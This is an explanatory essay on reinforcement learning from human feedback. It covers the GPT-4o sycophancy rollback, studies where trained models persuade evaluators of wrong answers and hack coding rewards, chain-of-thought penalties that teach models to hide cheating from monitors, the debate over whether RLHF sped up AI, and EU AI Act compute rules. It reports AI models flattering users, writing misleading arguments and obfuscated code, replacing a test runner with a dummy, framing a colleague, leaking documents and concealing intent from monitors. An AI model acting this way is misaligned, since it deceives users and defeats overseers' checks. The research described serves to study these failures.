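On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training itself.

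OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals together. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. In simplified form the total is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but that it believed they had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

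Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering one by 2 points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2, so training makes flattery more common, even though neither signal has changed and nobody has rewarded flattery on purpose.

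OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But those user trials relied on measures such as thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward, so a model that pleased people too much was bound to do well. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It also promised to change its review process so that behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability could block a release. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

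Although the update was not safety training, it shows that a developer can weaken a safeguard by adding one more source of human feedback, without changing the safeguard itself.

### Persuading raters of wrong answers

Training on human feedback can teach a model to exploit what raters fail to notice, as well as to flatter them. Wen and colleagues tested this with ordinary RLHF. They did not instruct the models to deceive, and the only incentive to do so came from existing flaws in human judgement. Most earlier experiments on misleading models had induced the deception deliberately.

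The researchers used two tasks where the right answer is known. In the first, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, a little shorter than words), picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on this task with two different reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model writes a program for a difficult problem. There were too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule agreed with human judgements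 almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

The researchers then hired new evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience, to judge answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned bonuses for correct judgements.

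| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

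Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain its results. The evaluators hadn't become careless either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF.

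Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards, it invented plausible statistics, picked out fragments of the passage that supported its answer, and kept its argument consistent. The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This made the programs harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet passed every test the evaluators wrote.

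For comparison, Wen and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than the algorithm. They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, although a similar one had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

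The models were small, the evaluators worked under time limits, and the programming reward simulated human feedback. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators. But they had a few minutes, while Wen and colleagues point out that people doing crowdsourced comparisons often spend about one. An InstructGPT-style preference score can't distinguish a model that has become more accurate from one that has become more convincing.

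### Safe in conversation, unsafe in agentic tasks

Checkable rewards do not remove the problem, because a model can also cheat the checker. Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model knowledge of such hacks, through instructions or synthetic documents, and then trained it on real coding tasks that could be hacked this way, in the company's own production training environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

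The researchers then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in conversation-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, using more varied situations in RLHF, and telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable, which seems to stop it from linking cheating with disobedience.

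Researchers disagree about how far the first part of the finding generalises. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. They fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three hacks, then trained it on programming problems where the hacks worked. The Olmo models learned to cheat, and the GPT-OSS models did not. The four Olmo runs had average misbehaviour rates of 5.7% to 12.8% over six tests. Most of that misbehaviour came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which rates ranged from 15% to 65% between runs.

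Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that reward hacking does not always spread into general misbehaviour. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and at one point replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, both trained models almost never misbehaved, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the choice of model matters, and that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat cheating as part of a malicious character.

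There is more evidence for the gap between chat and agentic tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took OpenAI models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned and fine-tuned them further on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. After 10,000 examples, a GPT-4.1 model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it gave a substantial number when an instruction at the start set up a coding context. This further training was supervised, which suggests that the gap comes from the narrow range of the examples and not from human-feedback rewards in particular.

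*It's Just a Small Weapon* contains a smaller example from a different kind of training, character training. Two of the character-trained models, given the role of an office agent, forwarded confidential documents to an outside address. The original gpt-oss-20b declined on the same prompt. The character-trained models refused direct requests more often than the original did, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that they were safer.

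### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating, usually with another model. In *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read the chain of thought could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, could monitor o3-mini this way. When the researchers lightly penalised models for reasoning that mentioned a plan to cheat, the models became both more capable and better behaved. Under heavier training of this kind, the models went on cheating but learned to leave the intention out of their reasoning.

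In October 2026 Google described a case where this had happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty meant for taking shortcuts had also been applied to the written reasoning, because the grader could see it. To measure the effect, Google went back to a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

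During the run, cheating-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. A developer who tracked only the words would have recorded a success. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, if the 26% rise in suspicious solutions reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would therefore reflect a change in how the model talked about its shortcuts while it continued to take them. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.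 However, the result with the penalty comes from one small run, and Google inferred the cheating from features of the solutions, which could miss some shortcuts and miscount others.

A model can stop explaining itself even when training doesn't specifically penalise its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with no KL penalty and one with β = 0.02, nominally the value that Ouyang and colleagues had used. With the penalty, the model more often reasoned its way towards an honest solution and then submitted a hack. Without it, the model was open about what it was doing. Golechha, Black and Bloom examined this contrast again in a follow-up. One possible explanation, which two runs can't settle, is that paragraphs of reasoning about cheating move a model further from its starting point than a few characters of code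 do, so the penalty falls mostly on the reasoning.

Anthropic has had accidents like Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's own disclosures. A technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, and a miscommunication about priorities exposed Opus 4's reasoning to the graders.

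Redwood, a research organisation that works on AI control, argues that a check of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99 times in 100. Redwood credits Anthropic with publishing the incidents and notes that its safety case for these models did not depend much on reading their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that accidents are not the main reason why Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do. Greenblatt mainly suspects ordinary training on the visible answer, because when a model does some of its thinking in the answer, judging the answer also trains how that thinking looks.

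## Did research on human feedback speed up AI development?

Some of the people who developed RLHF did so because they worried about dangerous AI. Critics in the AI safety community argue that RLHF turned language models into products people would pay for, which attracted money and competitors and brought dangerous AI closer. If they are right, RLHF could count as a capability technique because it sped up the whole industry, even if it never gave a model a new ability.

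### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, defended the research in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since 2015 he had thought that training on people's judgements was the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people can't always evaluate consequences, and because a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. The remedies that interested him, such as breaking a hard judgement into parts and handing some of them to AI assistants, all involved learning from expensive human feedback. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

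Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took a while to reach language models. Christiano's first prototype, in mid-2017, didn't look promising. Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team. By the time he left at the start of 2021, some of its members were working on a production version.

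Christiano thought research on RLHF had done little to hasten the danger by making AI more profitable. He said RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning (supervised training on good examples) worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then other people would have had good reason to build it. He added that safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also thought RLHF did not appear to increase the abilities that bear directly on risk.

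Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, a stock of unused potential that somebody later releases all at once. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realized what it could do. He preferred a world where training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because at the lower cost a developer could quickly scale up much further. He expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he thought early delay would help little. He did not defend all RLHF research on these grounds, and wanted researchers to show that each project addressed an important failure.

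### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. He also did not accept that others were about to do the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between the two models (it was closer to two and a half) and that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.

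Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk to ordinary users and making it easy to reach, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if every important event in AI were given a share of the credit as large as Habryka's estimate, the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

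Habryka then put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and guessed that about half of it could vary from year to year and that products explained half of that variation. That leaves $50–125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8% to 20%. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how to convert money into time and how much of the credit belonged to RLHF.

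| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner artificial general intelligence arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's effect | Modest; supervised training would have done about as well | At least half |
| Would others have built RLHF? | Yes, sooner or later | Not soon enough to cancel the effect |

By Habryka's figures, AI able to do most of what people can would arrive at least four to eight weeks earlier because of RLHF. By Christiano's, the difference would be one to three days if RLHF accounted for a tenth of ChatGPT's effect, a share chosen here only for illustration. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought such AI forward by perhaps a few days.

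Habryka expected more of the new money to go directly towards general AI, and factored in a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically. He worried more that the number of companies now competing would make regulation harder. After UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

### What supervised training could have done

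Christiano's case depends heavily on imitation learning being a good substitute for RLHF. The closest comparison at the time was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had supervised training on high-quality human-written examples, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano called the difference modest. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and ChatGPT plainly better at dialogue. Another credited ChatGPT's longer memory of the conversation, which need not come from RLHF.

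Microsoft's chatbot for its search engine Bing, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly in February 2023 that Habryka called it economically unviable. Relying on a guess from the writer Gwern, he assumed Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, which would suggest that a viable chatbot needed RLHF. But poor supervised training could explain much of the failure. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's early LaMDA did, though both also lacked RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages there to steer it.

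*What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, supports Habryka's view and cites a result from InstructGPT. Labellers preferred a small RLHF model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. The essay wrongly describes the larger model as fine-tuned with supervised learning, when it was plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues did find a further gain from RLHF over supervised fine-tuning, which makes supervised fine-tuning an imperfect substitute. But the hundredfold figure doesn't measure the size of that gain.

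In 2026 Google DeepMind found that supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of Gemini's safety behaviour. This supports Christiano's position, though the finding concerns much later models and examples. A ChatGPT trained only with supervised fine-tuning would probably have impressed the public, but OpenAI would have had more trouble keeping it presentable. Habryka thought earlier chatbots had lacked control over such details, including whether they made controversial remarks.

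### How long others would have taken

One critic told Christiano that his work had made no difference if other people would have built RLHF anyway. Christiano rejected this defence of himself, replying that most science and engineering has its effect by happening sooner than it otherwise would, and that doing things sooner matters a lot. The claim that RLHF was inevitable therefore settles little without an estimate of how much later others would have built it.

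Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, was the person most likely to have invented RLHF independently. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if somebody had argued forcefully that the work removed a commercial bottleneck. The former OpenAI researcher's account of DeepMind supports Habryka. Irving moved there from OpenAI, started its first large language model with a colleague in 2020, and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot fine-tuned with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had not expected it to work, and said afterwards that a real chatbot needed RLHF. The early RLHF efforts at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic thus all depended on people from one group.

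However, the commercial case was public well before ChatGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, recommended RLHF even to people interested only in capabilities, citing the same comparison between the small model and the large one. Other ideas have also become public despite safety researchers' silence. According to *What just happened?*, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it widely. In a comment on the essay, a member of a Prague research group recalls discussing in early 2023 how much language models would gain from a space to think in. The group wrote nothing about it, and companies developed reasoning models anyway.

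These cases suggest that others would have developed RLHF for chatbots without Christiano's group, but perhaps a year or more later. The 2017 method was public for years before any lab unconnected to the group applied it to a chatbot, although for much of that time language models were too weak for this to be worthwhile.

### Did waiting risk a larger jump?

The overhang argument has held up worst over time. It says that a delay is mostly wasted because progress catches up afterwards. If progress recovers 80% of a ten-week delay, two weeks of delay remain, and the catching up happens quickly. This requires that something other than the delayed work limits how far AI can go in the meantime, and that this limit does not change.

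The former OpenAI researcher argues that safety researchers defended speeding up whatever they were working on and assumed that something else would slow progress later. The last thing they expected to slow it was the supply of chips, which grew as investment rose. AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. Some of the same researchers, reportedly including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could improve its own algorithms very fast without more chips. In that case, adding hardware would not have removed the potential for a sudden jump.

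The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI that people can't easily check, replied to the essay. This researcher also found the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect, but thought that much of Christiano's other reasoning held up. The reply argued that it made sense to try RLHF before more elaborate methods, because otherwise nobody could tell whether those methods added anything. It also argued that many visible defects of AI products are failures to do what users want, so almost any success in safety will make the products sell better. The researcher thought this drawback should be weighed against the benefit that current models, which could do a lot of damage, mostly don't. The essay's author answered that such a comparison would depend on counterfactuals nobody can evaluate reliably, and would not say confidently that acceleration had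 been bad for the world. The author was objecting to people who justified whatever they already wanted to do.

*A note about differential technological development* rejects the common practice of approving research that advances safety more than capability. It treats serial time as a critical resource. If some safety work has to happen in sequence, extra researchers can't make up for lost years, and a project could help safety more than capability and still do harm. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, written from outside this community, objects instead that research on aligning AI with human intentions mostly solves the old problem of building something customers will buy, and is badly equipped to address the concrete suffering that AI might cause.

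The participants' later reflections were more modest than either side's opening position. Christiano conceded that the best argument against his work's value was that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well on GPT-3. He had expected it to work on much smaller models and was off by about two orders of magnitude, so safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF. He thought any harm came mainly from safety researchers helping to train language models at all. Irving later left industry for the UK government's AI Security Institute. He still thought many of the arguments for safety work inside AI companies were correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

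### Human preferences and open-ended rewards

By late 2024, concern had shifted to the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 and o3. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from that time, accepts RLHF as long as it does not dramatically raise capabilities, but objects to what it calls open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving complex problems. The post argues that a model trained to predict human text has little incentive to exceed human ability and does its longer reasoning in words that people can read. Rewarding final results, it argues, encourages a model to plan ahead, exceed human ability, and write whatever reasoning leads to the reward, whether or not that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

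One commenter, Seth, agreed but saw almost no chance that developers would stop. Seth also thought the concerns did not fully apply yet, because developers were rewarding correct answers to questions rather than actions in the world.

Another commenter thought the training could make AI safer, and gave the example of two models learning modular arithmetic (finding remainders). A large model learns to give the answer directly. A small one can't, so it learns by reinforcement to write out the steps, until it does as well as the large one. People can read the small model's steps, and can check that it relies on them by inserting errors and seeing whether its answers get worse. They can't inspect the large model's reasoning this way. For a fixed level of ability, the commenter preferred the small model. The post's author refused to treat the level of ability as fixed, because the first priority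 was to keep it below a dangerous level, and weaker systems were an advantage.

Later evidence partly supports each view. OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning made cheating much easier to catch, and Google's accidental training penalty showed how easily that reasoning can become less informative.

The commenter also asked why the objection should not apply to RLHF. The author answered that planning helps a model solve complex problems but helps little in writing a passage that a user will like. The training objective does not make this distinction, because the reward model in RLHF scores a whole answer and so can reward planning within it. Wen and colleagues' models, trained on human ratings, learned to build consistent arguments for wrong answers. The distinction therefore depends on what the training rewards and how much the model gains.

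### Research on a method and its use on one model

The acceleration Habryka described happened because knowledge and products spread through the industry. OpenAI published a method and released a popular chatbot, and staff took their experience elsewhere. A developer who now runs RLHF to stop one model from explaining nerve agents adds almost nothing to what competitors know. The run may make that model easier to sell, but restricting it would not recover the weeks Habryka thinks were lost. His argument supports controlling research and publication much more than it supports counting or licensing individual training runs.

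To regulate research on RLHF, a regulator would have to predict whether it will speed up AI development. The participants could not agree on whether it had, even with inside knowledge and years of evidence. In mid-2017, RLHF consisted of Atari games, a simulated backflip and an unpromising language prototype. A regulator testing whether the method dramatically increased a model's capabilities would have allowed it, and ChatGPT would still have followed. A single training run is easier to judge because a developer can test the model before and after it.

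*RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* argues against making reinforcement learning and search more powerful until there is a much better safety plan, but supports studying in depth how such systems can go wrong. RLHF research has often done both at once. Christiano and his colleagues had to teach systems new skills to test the method, and Wen and colleagues had to train models with it to study its flaws.

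## Do existing laws count human-feedback training?

The main laws on powerful AI do not regulate research on training methods. They place duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶. All four laws count RLHF towards the total, so they treat it as a capability technique in the mildest sense. None explicitly exempts safety fine-tuning. The AI Act leaves developers some room to argue for an exemption, though the compute at stake may be smaller than the measurement error.

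### What Europe counts

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. If training such a model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider, the company that puts it on the European market, must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to the model, order its withdrawal or fine the provider up to 3% of its global turnover if the provider fails in these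 duties.

Under Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, the total includes computation that a developer spends before release on work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The recital's examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the making of synthetic data. A developer could argue from the word "intended" that if a run serves only to make a model refuse requests for nerve agents, its FLOP should not count, because its purpose is not to enhance capabilities. But the recital describes what the total "includes", which is not a complete list, and Article 51 itself refers simply to the computation used for training. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles.

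In July 2025 the European Commission gave its own reading in Annex A.1 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The annex quotes the recital and then sets a broader rule, under which providers should generally account for all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that contributes directly to updating its parameters. Every RLHF run updates parameters, whatever the developer told the labellers to prefer, so on this reading the nerve-agent run counts.

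The wording implies that every parameter update contributes to capability, although safety training can reduce capability. Still, the rule is easy to apply because nobody has to prove a training run's purpose or effect.

The Commission also lists computation that a provider may leave out of its count, including the training of auxiliary models such as reward models. The annex gives the following results for RLHF and related work.

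| Computation | Does it count towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Updating the model by reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Writing the answers that reinforcement learning then scores | Probably |
| Training the reward model | No |
| Running the reward model to score answers | Unclear |
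| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No, if purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research that only teaches people better methods | No |
| Training the stronger model used as a teacher in distillation | No |

The two uncertain rows can be large. For an ordinary language model, the Commission approximates training computation as

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. By the usual rule of thumb, two of the six operations run the model forwards over the text, and the other four work out how to change the parameters. In reinforcement learning the model must also write each answer before it can learn from it, at a cost of about two more operations per parameter and token. If the reward model is as large as the model in training, scoring the answer takes another two. So for every six operations that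 clearly count, there may be two that probably do and two whose status is open. The annex covers the writing of answers only by analogy: it counts the generation of private synthetic data, and an answer that a model writes and then learns from fits that description.

Red-teaming can also be hard to classify. Computation spent testing whether a model misbehaves isn't counted. But if the developer then trains the model on the transcripts, as Bai and colleagues did with their harmlessness data, the red-teaming no longer seems purely diagnostic, because the generated text becomes training data.

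The guidelines treat distillation leniently, despite the evidence that it can add abilities. The smaller model's developer counts the computation used to generate private solutions with the stronger model and to train on them, but not the computation used to train the stronger model.

### A model close to the line

Suppose that a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10²⁴ on private synthetic data and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on training the model by RLHF. It also trains a reward model, which it need not count. The total is

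8 + 1 + 1.5 = 10.5, or 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is 5% above the threshold. Now suppose that 0.6 × 10²⁴ of the RLHF went on safety: refusals, admissions of uncertainty and staying within instructions. If the developer could separate that part and leave it out, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, 1% below the threshold, and the presumption would not apply.

The developer must thus notify the Commission only if the safety updates count, because the rest of the training comes to between 9.4 and 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the updates add 0.6 × 10²⁴. Exempting them would make no difference if the rest came to less than 9.4 × 10²⁴, since the total would be under the threshold anyway, or to more than 10 × 10²⁴, since the rest alone would exceed it.

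How the developer counts sampled answers can matter as much. If the 1.5 × 10²⁴ covers only the updates, generating the answers adds about a third of that, or 0.5 × 10²⁴, and the total becomes 1.10 × 10²⁵. Leaving out the safety training and its share of the sampling would then remove 0.8 × 10²⁴, and the remaining 1.02 × 10²⁵ would still be above the threshold.

Measurement is a further difficulty. The Commission accepts any method of estimation that the provider judges accurate to within 30%. One method multiplies the number of chips N, the time they ran L, their peak speed H and the share of that speed they achieved U:

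C = N · L · H · U.

In one example, the Commission assumes that a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second achieves half that speed. At that rate, 5.9 million chip-hours come to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer estimated 47% instead of 50%, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁴. Lowering the utilisation estimate by three points would therefore bring the total below the 10²⁵ threshold, as would exempting all the safety training.

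Even with this margin, a developer must use its best judgement and document its assumptions, but an official would struggle to prove that 9.9 × 10²⁴ was wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders from signatories including The Future Society and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute.

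It is also unclear whether RLHF done after release counts. Providers must estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, including the RLHF they plan to do months later, and must keep monitoring it throughout the model's life. Recital 111, however, refers to methods used "prior to deployment", and developers often keep adjusting a model after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The guidelines treat such later work by the same company as part of the same model, which suggests that it counts, but the recital gives a provider grounds to object.

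The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a provider that relied on Recital 111 to leave safety updates out of its training compute count would be contradicting the interpretation the Commission uses for enforcement. Under the current texts, the Commission has the better argument, because Article 51 is broad and the recital's list is open-ended.

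### Safety training as a duty

A provider above the threshold can still try to rebut the presumption with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission will consider, among other things, how far the model's computation exceeds the threshold, so the developer at 1.05 × 10²⁵ would have a better chance than one at 5 × 10²⁵. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

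The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless. In the Commission's view, a capable model with mitigations still poses systemic risk, and the mitigations are part of how the provider manages that risk. So refusal training does not lower the model's classification, but the provider can use it to meet the duties that come with the systemic-risk classification.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, takes the same approach. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, lists changing a model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests, as an example of a suitable mitigation. A single RLHF run can therefore push a model over the threshold and also serve as evidence that its provider is meeting the obligations that apply above it.

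A developer well above the 10²⁵ threshold takes on no new duties by doing more safety training. A developer slightly below it has a small incentive to do less safety training, or to switch to safeguards that involve no training, such as filters on the model's output.

### Other firms that modify a model

The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If another firm had done the 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RLHF, it would have used 14% of the original total and would have no obligations as a provider of the model. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1, at about 5% of pre-training compute, would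 also fall far below the threshold.

If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model counts as one with systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, where 10²³ is the level above which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a deliberate choice to spare most firms that adapt models. A firm that crosses it only has to document its own changes and new data, but if the original model carried systemic risk, the firm also takes on the duties for such models.

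The same RLHF run therefore counts in full when the original developer does it but usually has no legal consequence when another company does. That is defensible for capability, since small runs rarely transform a model, but less so for safety. A firm can fine-tune away a model's refusals with far less than a third of the original computation, yet doing so may greatly change the model's systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a firm as a provider, but firms have little reason to expect this because the FAQ describes the figure as the specific condition.

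### Has Europe changed the threshold?

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to delay and simplify other duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives the text of the amendments, shows no changes between Articles 50 and 56, so the 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51 stands. In May 2026, the European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models but describes the same 10²³ criterion, so the dates are weak evidence of a revision.

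Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold. The Commission had not committed to one, although the Act lets it amend the figure without new legislation. A report for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes regular reviews and assessments by expert groups. A higher threshold would solve the problem for the developer in the example but create the same problem for developers with larger models.

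### The American state laws

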